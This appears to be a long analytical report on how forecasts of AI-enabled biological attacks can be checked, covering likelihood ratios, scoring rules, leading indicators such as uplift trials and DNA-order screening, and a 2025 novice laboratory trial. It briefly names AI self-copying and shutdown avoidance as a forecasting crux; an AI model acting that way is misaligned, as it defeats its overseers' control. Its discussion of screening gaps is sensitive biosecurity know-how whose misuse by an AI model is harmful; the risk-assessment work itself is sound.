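The rule of three is a shortcut to the same answer. After n observations without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n. To derive this, call the rate p and solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n × p is about 3. Excluding a rate of 1.5% therefore takes about 3 ÷ 0.015 = 200 observations without an event.

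Doctors use this rule when a treatment has caused no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of zero complication rates. It also has a place in drug regulation, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. But a drug company can enrol 3,000 patients at once and, if none of them has a given side effect, exclude a risk above 1 in 1,000. Forecasters have only one world to observe, so they gain just one year of data each year.

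The shortcut is too rough for fewer than about 30 observations. Under the exact formula, five quiet years rule out only yearly risks above 45%. Either method gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it, so the 45% figure doesn't imply that the risk is anywhere near that high.

| Claimed yearly risk | Chance of five quiet years | Quiet years needed to exclude the claim at the 95% level |
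|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 98.5% | About 1,000 |
| 1.5% | 92.7% | About 200 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

As the table shows, silence can refute a forecast that assigns a high enough probability to harm. If someone forecasts a 50% chance of a major AI-enabled epidemic every year, five years without one would be strong evidence against that forecast. The experts' median forecasts are much too low for five years of silence to refute them.

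### An indicator that should happen often

Suppose a leading indicator should occur twice a year if the danger is real and once every two years if it is not (these rates are invented). If the danger is real, the chance of an event on any given day is 2 in 365, so the chance that all 365 days pass without one is about 13.5%. If the danger is not real, the same method gives about a 61% chance of a silent year.

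A silent year is therefore about 4.5 times more probable if the danger is not real than if it is. Someone who initially gave the danger a 50% chance of being real would lower that to 18% after one silent year and to about 5% after two. Silence would reach a likelihood ratio of 10 in about a year and a half, compared with 190 years for epidemics.

The strength of silence as evidence against a forecast depends on the gap between the number of events expected if the danger is real and the number expected if it is not. If no events occur, the likelihood ratio against the danger is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that gap. The gap grows by 1.5 events a year for the invented indicator and by 0.012 a year for epidemics. A ratio of 10 requires a gap of about 2.3 events, however long that takes to accumulate.

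Years that are not silent can be harder to interpret than one might think:

| Events seen in a year | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 60.7% | 4.5 to 1 against the danger |
| 1 | 27.1% | 30.3% | 1.1 to 1 against |
| 2 | 27.1% | 7.6% | 3.6 to 1 for |
| 3 | 18.0% | 1.3% | About 14 to 1 for |

A single incident in a year is very weak evidence here, and it counts slightly against the danger. Newspapers would probably report it as confirmation of the danger, which is a good reason to write down the expected numbers before anything happens.

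The weakness of this method is that someone has to estimate the rates. If a real danger would produce only 0.6 events a year instead of two, a silent year has a likelihood ratio of just 1.1. An indicator makes a forecast quicker to check, but people can still argue afterwards that the expected incident rate was too high.

### Incidents that nobody sees

The arithmetic so far assumes that every incident becomes known, but some may go unreported. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of many trials, advises readers of a "zero events" report to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglary with one where only 10% do. Burglary is probably rare in the first city, but in the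 second it could be common among the residents who said nothing.

The expected number of visible incidents shrinks in proportion to the share that is discovered. Suppose investigators and journalists discover 20% of the incidents in the invented indicator. The expected number of visible incidents then falls from 2 to 0.4 a year if the danger is real, and from 0.5 to 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio for a silent year drops from 4.5 to 1.35, so the combined ratio takes almost eight silent years to reach 10. If they discover only 10%, it takes about 15 years.

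Each discovered incident still quadruples the odds that the danger is real, provided that investigators find the same share of incidents either way. But if a company starts looking harder once a model reaches a threshold, it will find more incidents even if their true number hasn't changed.

For AI misuse, the visible share could easily be small. Somebody has to notice the incident, make it public and establish that the attacker used AI. If each step happens half the time, only one incident in eight will count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, describes several of these difficulties. Incident records often lack detail on which AI tools an attacker used, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. The public record of ricin incidents that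 Righetti reviewed may be just as incomplete.

Silence is even weaker evidence against a forecast when the share of incidents that come to light is uncertain. If an analyst thinks it equally likely that all incidents come to light and that only a tenth do, the likelihood ratio of a silent year is about 1.6. A silent year would also give the analyst reason to suspect that detection is poor, so it would lower their estimate of the danger less than it otherwise might.

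### Why scores don't help much

Forecasting tournaments rank people with scoring rules. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines the two most common ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero at best and otherwise negative.

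| Forecast for one year | Brier, quiet year | Brier, epidemic | Logarithmic, quiet year | Logarithmic, epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.000225 | 0.970 | −0.015 | −4.20 |
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 | −0.003 | −5.81 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Minus infinity |

After a year without an epidemic, all three forecasters score well, and the one who called an epidemic impossible scores best. Under the Brier score, that forecaster can also score best on average over the long run. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true rate. If the true risk is 0.3%, someone who calls an epidemic impossible should score better on average than someone who says 0.7%. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes that the score does not reliably pick the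 better of two forecasts, and that it becomes less reliable as events get rarer.

The logarithmic score avoids this because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls an event impossible and is wrong. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) prefers it for rare events such as droughts in Britain. Serafini and colleagues think the choice should depend on how dangerous overconfidence would be, which also points to the logarithmic score for epidemics.

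But the logarithmic score is no faster at identifying the better forecaster. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that a forecaster's total logarithmic score measures the probability they gave to the whole run of outcomes, if the events are independent. The gap between two forecasters' totals is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. In a quiet year, the scores for the forecasts of 1.5% and 0.3% differ by 0.012, so a gap equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 10 again takes 190 years.

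Earthquake researchers have this problem too, even with more data. Serafini and colleagues compared two forecasts over 10,000 cases, one giving each case a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. They declared a winner only when a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. When the higher forecast was correct, there was no winner 79% of the time under the Brier score and 70% under the logarithmic score. When the lower forecast was correct, there was no winner about 85% of the time under either score. The higher forecast implied ten earthquakes across all the cases. With a 1.5% chance of an epidemic each year, ten epidemics would take about 667 years on average.

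Serafini and colleagues recommend checking beforehand whether the expected amount of data could tell the forecasts apart. For a forecast of catastrophe, a quick check shows that it could not.

Superforecasters may well be good at telling 0.3% from 1.5%, but a good average score on more ordinary questions is weak evidence of it. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin tosses gets about 0.1, which is better.

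Mistakes in judging outcomes also matter more when events are rare. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for an AI search tool that judged how questions had turned out. If the true yearly risk were 0.3% and judges got 1% of years wrong, they would record an epidemic in about 1.3% of years, and the forecaster who said 1.5% would look almost exactly right.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that scoring people only on the extreme events that happened can discredit even the most skilful forecasters, and that the remedy is to count all the cases. Otherwise, someone who predicts an epidemic every year will seem skilful when one occurs, because their false alarms are not counted.

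*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way to give forecasters feedback within days. In this method, called reciprocal scoring, teams of accurate forecasters predict another team's median answer. This may encourage careful thought about probabilities below 1%, but two teams can agree and both be wrong about epidemics.

### Pooling many forecasts

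A forecast of one rare event can take centuries to test, but forecasts of many unrelated rare events can be tested together in much less time. Suppose forecasters give each of 200 unrelated disasters a 1.5% chance of happening in the coming year. If they are right, about three should happen, and the chance of none is 5%. If the true risks are all 0.3%, the chance of none is 55%. One year with no disasters would then give a likelihood ratio of about 11 in favor of the lower risk, the same as 200 silent years for a single disaster.

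This is a sound reply to the claim that nobody can ever check small probabilities, but it shows only whether the forecasters tend to exaggerate, not whether they were right about biology. They might be too alarmed about epidemics and too relaxed about dam failures, and the errors would cancel out in the total. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election, where someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about who will be pope.

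Pooling also fails if the outcomes depend on the same unknown fact. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election, so one guess could determine a forecaster's score on all of them. Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks could easily have the same problem. Suppose the 200 disasters are all attacks that can happen only if AI gives novices real practical help. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that it does, in which case each attack has a 15% chance of happening. Each attack still has a 1.5% chance overall, but the chance that none of them happens is now 90%, because none can happen without that help.

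A more sceptical forecaster might see only a 2% chance that AI helps enough, which makes each attack 0.3% likely and a silent year 98% likely. After a silent year, the likelihood ratio between the two forecasters is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, compared with 11 when the disasters were unrelated. The 200 forecasts now amount to little more than one forecast about whether AI helps novices. If it does, about 30 attacks should follow, and critics who treated them as separate events would wrongly conclude that the first forecaster was wrong by a factor of ten.

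Some dependence of this kind is likely in practice. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified because AI abilities tend to improve together. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that no single surprise affects every score. Even then, an event as large as the COVID-19 pandemic would affect nearly every question in its period.

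Karger and colleagues recommend choosing early-warning indicators that are closely related to the eventual harm but only weakly related to one another. This is difficult because anything that makes the harm more likely tends to make all of its indicators more common. That connection is acceptable, since the indicators are meant to reveal it, but other shared causes weaken the evidence, such as a government that keeps every biological investigation secret. Two silent indicators with a ratio of 4.5 each would together give about 20 if nothing else connected them. If secrecy means that one is always silent when the other is, the second adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 4.5.

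## Which earlier signs could be forecast instead?

Epidemics are so rare that a harm forecast that can be checked within a few years has to include leading indicators. A useful indicator is much more likely to occur if the danger is real than if it is not. It also occurs often enough to be counted, and someone independent of the company that set the threshold can observe it.

Few events do well on all of these criteria. Police might find a terrorist with a finished virus, which would be nearly conclusive, but decades could pass without such a case even if AI had made one far more likely. People probably ask chatbots about pathogens every day, but most of them are students, researchers or merely curious, and they would ask even if AI couldn't help anyone build a weapon. Independent counting matters because a low number makes the company's safeguards look effective, while a high one may bring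 lawsuits or regulation.

Terrorism also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI. Righetti points out that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. If biological plots surged similarly just after a model met a threshold, a forecaster who only counted plots would blame the model. Comparing biological plots with other crimes would help. If AI is the cause, biological plots should become more common relative to bombings and shootings, and untrained people should get further with them than they used to.

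### How forecasters looked for questions that would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute searched for good indicators of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The search was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

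The study had 22 participants, eleven on each side. The concerned side consisted of experts whom FRI found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two sides barely changed their estimates. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with the fall on the concerned side. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

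FRI asked the participants to propose "cruxes", questions whose answers would change one side's estimate as much as possible. Most were due to be answered by 2030. The event in a good crux must also have a reasonable chance of happening, because an event that would greatly change someone's view is of little use if they are almost certain it won't occur.

FRI illustrates this with two imaginary participants, each considering a different event:

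| | Risk of catastrophe now | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

In each row, the last two figures, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the current risk. The sceptic's answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, meaning that the sceptic must think the event is about 3.5 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. The concerned participant has a reassuring event in mind and must think it is about five times as likely if there will be no catastrophe as if there will be one.

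FRI estimates that questions like these are 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of the participants on each side had a question at least this informative.

FRI scored questions by how much the answer should change one person's belief (value of information) and how much closer it should bring two people who disagree (value of discrimination). One of the best questions by the second measure was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

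This question was useful to both sides because the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views, and the concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. Otherwise, the best questions for each side were quite different. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know about AI safety research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

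Progress in many AI abilities turned out to be a weak crux, which is a problem for using test scores as leading indicators. Participants on both sides already expected powerful AI by 2100, so more evidence of progress gave them little reason to change their minds. They disagreed more about whether AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

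A highly informative question for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. A company could not use the answer as an indicator of harm, because it would be measuring opinion again. But the question's usefulness suggests that some of the evidence people are waiting for is hard to name in advance.

The same exercise might work better in biology. Forecasters of biological attacks disagree about quantities that people can partly measure now, such as how many novices succeed in a laboratory, whereas few events before 2030 can settle what AI will do by 2100.

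### Conditional trees

FRI tried another way of finding indicators in a study of AI risk that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes asking experts to build simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how one event changes the probability of another. The final outcome is at one end of the tree, and each earlier event splits the forecast into a branch where it happens and one where it doesn't.

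Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster puts the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic at 1% and the chance that a trial will find large gains for novices at 20%. The forecaster would raise the risk estimate to 3% if the trial found such gains and lower it to 0.5% if it did not. If the trial did find them, the forecaster sees a 25% chance that police will also uncover a novice who has made a dangerous virus. That discovery would raise the estimate from 3% to 7.5%, and without it the estimate would fall to 1.5%.

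The tree improves on a plain list of questions because it shows what a second sign adds once the first is known. In the adversarial collaboration, FRI could not say how participants would respond to several answers together, because it had not asked how the questions were related.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on a public forecasting website, lists the four nearer-term questions that a study found most informative about its "ultimate question", whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Three of the four are whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, will double every two years from 2023 to 2030; whether anybody will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it seeks power; and whether AI will cause a catastrophe before 2050 to which the response is insufficient. According to Metaculus, 21 AI experts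 and a group of skilled generalist forecasters took part in the study.

Two of these have deadlines in 2050, and one requires a catastrophe to happen first. They may be very informative about the end of the century, but a company deciding what to do with a model this year cannot wait for them. Anyone choosing indicators for such a decision would have to set the deadline first, then look for the most informative event that could happen before it.

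### Candidates in biology

The table shows five possible indicators of AI-enabled biological attacks.

| Indicator | Who holds the records | How often it occurs now |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory uplift trials | The researchers and companies that run them | Very rarely; Righetti knew of no public study of novices when he wrote in 2025 |
| Foiled or failed attempts | Police and intelligence services; public databases have some cases | 13 known cases of individuals seeking biological agents other than toxins from 1993 to 2024 |
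| Prosecutions | Courts and prosecutors | Rarely; only about one ricin incident every three years becomes public in the United States |
| Suspicious DNA orders | The companies that make DNA | Probably often, since screening also flags harmless orders |
| Misuse reported by AI developers | Each developer, for its own models | Hard to tell, since developers decide what to disclose |

The uplift trial is the only one of these signs that people can produce on demand, and a single trial can be very informative. Suppose 50 STEM graduates spend three months trying to make a harmless virus with AI's help. On Righetti's figures, each has an 11% chance of success if AI has reached his laboratory threshold and a 1% chance if AI adds nothing. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.3% in the first case and about 60% in the second. A trial with no successes would therefore be about 200 times as likely if AI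 adds nothing as if it has reached the threshold.

But a trial measures only part of what an attacker must do. Participants have a working laboratory, legal materials and no reason to fear arrest. The organisers can pay them to keep going, whereas Righetti expects most attackers to give up within three months. These differences could make AI look more dangerous than it is. A trial can also understate the danger, since developers may have released better models by the time the results appear. AI helped novices less than most forecasters expected in the 2025 trial, but that result is reassuring only about the models tested.

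Foiled and failed attempts are closer to the harm itself. Righetti thinks the public databases miss many of them, because a plot is easier to notice once somebody has obtained a weapon. One large database has only three plots that ended at an early stage, which he considers too few. He also notes, citing a 2022 US government assessment, that reporting is not mandatory for ideologically motivated crimes handled by state or local authorities. If the gaps are as wide as they seem to be for ricin, a forecast based on the public count would fail once somebody counted the attempts properly.

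Prosecutions are useful because courts establish the facts, sometimes including how the defendant used AI, but they come late. Righetti cites research that found an average of 1,900 days, or more than five years, between a lone terrorist's first preparation and arrest. If biological plots are similar, we could learn almost nothing from two years without a prosecution after a model meets a threshold. Some cases never reach court. The FBI suspects that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001, but he died before prosecutors could charge him.

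DNA suppliers see a much earlier stage. Many screen orders for dangerous sequences, and an industry consortium of 34 companies reportedly accounts for about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity, though Righetti quotes a source calling that figure little more than an educated guess. Screening was voluntary when he wrote, and companies differed in whether they reported a suspicious order or only refused it.

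The number of flagged orders would be a poor indicator without further checks. In one study that Righetti cites, the most popular screening method wrongly flagged 5% to 20% of a set of harmless sequences, and other methods 0.5%. Even at the lower rate, a million harmless orders would produce 5,000 false alarms, and nobody would notice a few extra orders from attackers among them. The number of flagged orders would also change whenever suppliers updated their software. A better indicator would be the number of orders that still look suspicious after investigators contact the customer, provided that suppliers report these orders to one independent body.

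AI developers may see the earliest signs, because a person planning an attack might ask a model for help before buying anything. Righetti notes that followers of some extremist ideologies have already experimented with AI. But a company's count of such cases depends on how many users it has, how sensitive its filters are and how hard its staff look, and all of these may change when a model meets a threshold. Developers also can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers. Developers are the least independent of the five sources, unless an outside body can inspect the cases.

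### How many attempts should there be?

Righetti does not calculate the number of attempts himself, but multiplying his population figures by his attempt rates gives between two and three a year worldwide, and about five once AI reaches his thresholds. The table splits these totals by group and lists them beside the attacks in his model.

| | Attempts a year without the AI capability | Attempts a year with it | Attacks a year without it | Attacks a year with it |
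|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.0059 | 0.012 |
| STEM graduates | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.0016 | 0.034 |
| Others | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0003 | 0.010 |
| Total | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.0077 | 0.056 |

Nearly all of these attempts fail. About one in 340 leads to an attack without the capability, and about one in 94 with it.

Righetti may not have meant his rates to be used like this. His formula applies them only to people who could already make the virus, so it leaves out everyone who would try and fail. But he bases the rates on numbers of plots in whole populations, so it is reasonable to apply them to whole groups. An appendix to his report gives a much lower rate of about one person in a billion a year, compared with one STEM graduate in 33 million in the main text.

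If the higher rates are right and every attempt is discovered, we should expect about 8 attempts in three years without the capability's effect and about 16 with it. A count of 8 would favour the rate without the effect by a likelihood ratio of about 10, and a count of 16 would favour the rate with the effect by a ratio of about 23. Three years is a practical period for a review.

If investigators detect only one attempt in five, they would expect to find one or two in three years at the lower rate and about three at the higher. Finding two would be only 1.2 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher. Collecting as much evidence as before would take five times as long, or 15 years.

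The estimate that one attempt in five comes to light may be roughly right. The 13 known cases of individuals seeking biological agents other than toxins amount to about 0.4 a year, or roughly one-sixth of the 2.6 a year. But many of those people wanted agents that don't spread between people, so the share of epidemic plots that comes to light could be much smaller. If the appendix's rate of one in a billion is right, there would be only about 0.2 attempts a year among all 220 million people. Recognising a doubling would then typically take more than 30 years if every attempt were detected, and about 170 years if one in five were.

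Counting attempts also misses most of the danger, because AI mainly helps people succeed. In this calculation, attempts double while attacks increase sevenfold. Investigators could instead count attempts by people with enough skill to make the virus. On Righetti's inputs, these would rise from about one every 60 years to one every five. Each such case would multiply the odds that the danger is real by about 12, compared with 2 for an ordinary attempt. But even with perfect detection, it would take about 13 years without such a case to reach a likelihood ratio of 10 against the danger. It may be best to record every attempt and how far it got, so that reviewers can use both the frequent weak signs and the rare strong ones.

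### Warning levels below the threshold

Test results could also give earlier signs if companies used more of them as triggers. There is a wide range of ability between Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons, and CB-2, which covers novel ones. A June 2026 proposal would keep both as red lines but add intermediate warning levels.

Honest testers will tend to decide that a model has not reached the CB-2 threshold, because showing that it has takes much more evidence. No company can ethically test whether its model helps somebody build and release a new biological weapon, so it has to rely on partial evidence. It can conclude that a model falls short of CB-2 by finding one step where the model is weak or untested, but it needs evidence about almost every step to conclude that the model meets the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2,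 yet it introduced protective measures for both kinds of risk.

Under the proposal, each warning level would concern a particular bottleneck and rely on data that companies can collect, such as how long people take to complete a task with AI or how often a human has to correct the model. The company would decide in advance which results lead to which protections. If it then chose not to act, it would have to explain why. The proposal leaves experts to work out the levels.

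Warning levels would also make harm forecasts easier to test, because a company could record an expected number of incidents for each one. If the danger is real, untrained people should get a little further each time a model passes another level. A steady rise over several levels would be harder to dismiss as a coincidence than a single jump. If the number of serious attempts stayed flat, the tests might be measuring a bottleneck that doesn't hold attackers back. But more levels mean more false alarms, and a company might respond by setting levels that require very little of it.

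In August 2026, SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argued that warning signs are harder to see in biology than in cybersecurity. The title refers to Claude Mythos, whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software had alarmed the US government. Testers can watch an AI model carry out much of a cyberattack itself, but in biology a person still has to obtain materials, use equipment and make experiments work. SecureBio therefore expects the help AI gives to increase gradually, with no single clear line, and warns that policymakers may not agree on what counts as dangerous.

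This is a good reason not to rely on a single trigger. Still, the physical work that keeps software tests from detecting the danger also leaves traces, such as purchases, rented rooms and laboratory waste, but somebody has to look for them. Righetti gives the example of an illegal biology laboratory in Reedley, California, which the authorities found because of a building violation, without knowing it was a laboratory.

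One early sign is SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several biological tests into one score. The index is easy to update and is produced outside the AI companies. It has risen over successive generations of models, but it would probably have done so whether or not models were making attacks easier. A reader of SecureBio's article asked how anyone could prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. Some newer models also score lower than older ones because they refuse risky questions, so the index reflects both a model's ability and its safeguards. A forecast of unmitigated risk would need scores from versions of the models that do not refuse.

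### When the signs rise but no catastrophe follows

Any of these indicators could rise for years while attackers remained unable to cause an epidemic. Righetti cites a count of only nine deaths from biological terrorism worldwide between 1970 and 2019. Attempts with ricin could increase tenfold without making an epidemic more likely, because ricin doesn't spread from person to person.

His model shows why one sign is not enough for a forecast. If AI raised STEM graduates' chance of laboratory success to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness to try rose, to one person per million a year, expected deaths would be below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. A forecaster who saw one change and wrongly assumed the other would greatly overestimate the danger.

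The indicators also don't measure whether a released virus could start an epidemic. Righetti sees only a 40% chance that at least one virus with a known design could do so. If none could, the epidemic that the threshold is meant to prevent would not follow, even if more people attempted attacks and more succeeded in the laboratory. The experts and superforecasters who answered a similar question were split between those confident that such a design exists and those confident that it does not.

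An epidemic of this kind requires every step to succeed, so a rising indicator is weaker evidence for the forecast of a catastrophe than a flat one is against it. If well-run trials keep showing that novices fail even with the best models, the forecast loses much of its support, whatever is true of the other steps. Success by novices would still leave the remaining steps uncertain. It might justify safeguards, since nobody would want to find out by experiment whether the last step works, but it would not show that the estimate of deaths was right.

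Flat indicators are less reassuring about skilled attackers. Without AI, biology PhDs make fewer than 2% of the attempts in the calculation above but account for about three-quarters of the attacks. In Righetti's scenario, AI doubles their chance of success without making them more willing to try. One of them could therefore carry out an attack with AI's help before the number of attempts changed, and a trial with novices would not have measured that help.

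## How accurate have recorded forecasts of this kind been?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that measures how AI changes what people can do in biology, ran a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted some of the steps needed to make a virus, half of them with help from AI. Before anyone knew the results, the 77 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey predicted them. Unlike their forecasts of an outbreak in 2028, these predictions can already be checked, and they concern one of the steps on which the outbreak forecasts depend.

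### What the novices had to do

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. About four in five were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The AI group could use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety filters switched off, so the results are relevant to unmitigated risk.

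Participants attempted five tasks. The researchers treated three of them as the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. Participants received a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included materials they did not need, but no protocol. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions, and the scientists who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

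The main measure of success was completing all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began, and their statistical plan before they knew who was in which group, which kept them from switching to a more striking measure afterwards. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design. Righetti, whose calculation of the risk from lone attackers appears earlier, was one of the trial's two senior authors.

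Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, and so did five in the internet group.

### Predictions against results

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate. A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group. The researchers had been even more optimistic. They sized the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI.

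Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters' predictions were the closest, followed by those of biosecurity experts and then virologists, although virologists know the laboratory work best. One possible reason is that experts forget how hard a technique was to learn. But the statistical support for the ranking is weak, because none of these comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The p-value was 0.065 for the virologists' predictions against everyone else's for the AI group, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6.5% of the time. For the superforecasters against all the experts, it was 0.24 for the AI group and 0.73 for the internet group.

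Parry and colleagues also redrew their sample of forecasters at random many times to test whether the ranking held. Superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the draws. The ranking is therefore more likely than not to be correct, but one would want firmer evidence before replacing a panel of virologists with superforecasters.

The ranking also depends on whether one scores forecasts of the success rate or of the increase from AI. The virologists badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. When Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all the tasks, their best estimate for the core sequence was an increase of about a third, with wide uncertainty. So the virologists may have judged the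 effect of AI better than the superforecasters did, even though they were worse at judging what novices can already do. A harm forecast needs both numbers, because a company needs the increase to know what its model changes, and a government needs the success rate to know how many people could make a virus.

The trial shows that an intermediate result can reveal which forecasts are more accurate much sooner than waiting for an epidemic. Suppose one forecaster is certain that the true success rate with AI is 27% and another that it is 16%. Four successes among 77 people are about 3,500 times as probable under the lower rate. Eight weeks of laboratory work would therefore provide much stronger evidence for choosing between these two forecasts than 190 years without an epidemic would for choosing between forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5%. Real forecasters attach ranges to their predictions, so few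 of them were as wrong as that ratio suggests. Still, the median prediction for the AI group was clearly too high. The 12% prediction for the internet group was more consistent with the result, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

### What so few successes can show

With so few successes, a couple of lucky participants could have changed which group did better. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes this point in its summary and concludes, with some confidence, that AI did not have a large effect.

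In the trial, novices' success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The forecasters' medians imply a multiple of about 2.25, which is inside the interval. The trial therefore did not quite refute their prediction of how much AI would multiply success, although it did refute their prediction of how many novices would succeed with AI.

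Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Such a trial would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The trial was large enough for the success rates they had expected, but beginners found the work much harder than the pilot tests had suggested.

The limits are tighter when the difference is measured in percentage points, which matter more for the number of capable attackers. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a 95% interval from roughly 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti's threshold is met if AI adds 10 points to the share of STEM graduates who can make influenza within three months. The mid-2025 models probably fell short of it, because the top of the interval is below 10 points and influenza is generally harder to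 make than the virus in the trial. The comparison is not exact, because his threshold allows about a month more than the participants had.

The individual tasks give a more favourable picture of AI:

| Task | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
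| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant among all 153 participants. The gain in growing cells is close to significant (p = 0.059), and it is significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 80% of the AI group succeeded compared with 62.5% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of the steps, more of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who finishes the fifth step of a task has also finished the first four. A few able participants can therefore put one group ahead on nearly every step. A statistical model that allows for the order of the steps gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that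 AI helped people get further.

Hong and colleagues also fitted another model that combined evidence across all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. It does suggest that the true effect was probably positive and modest, whereas the main result alone might give the wrong impression that AI was useless.

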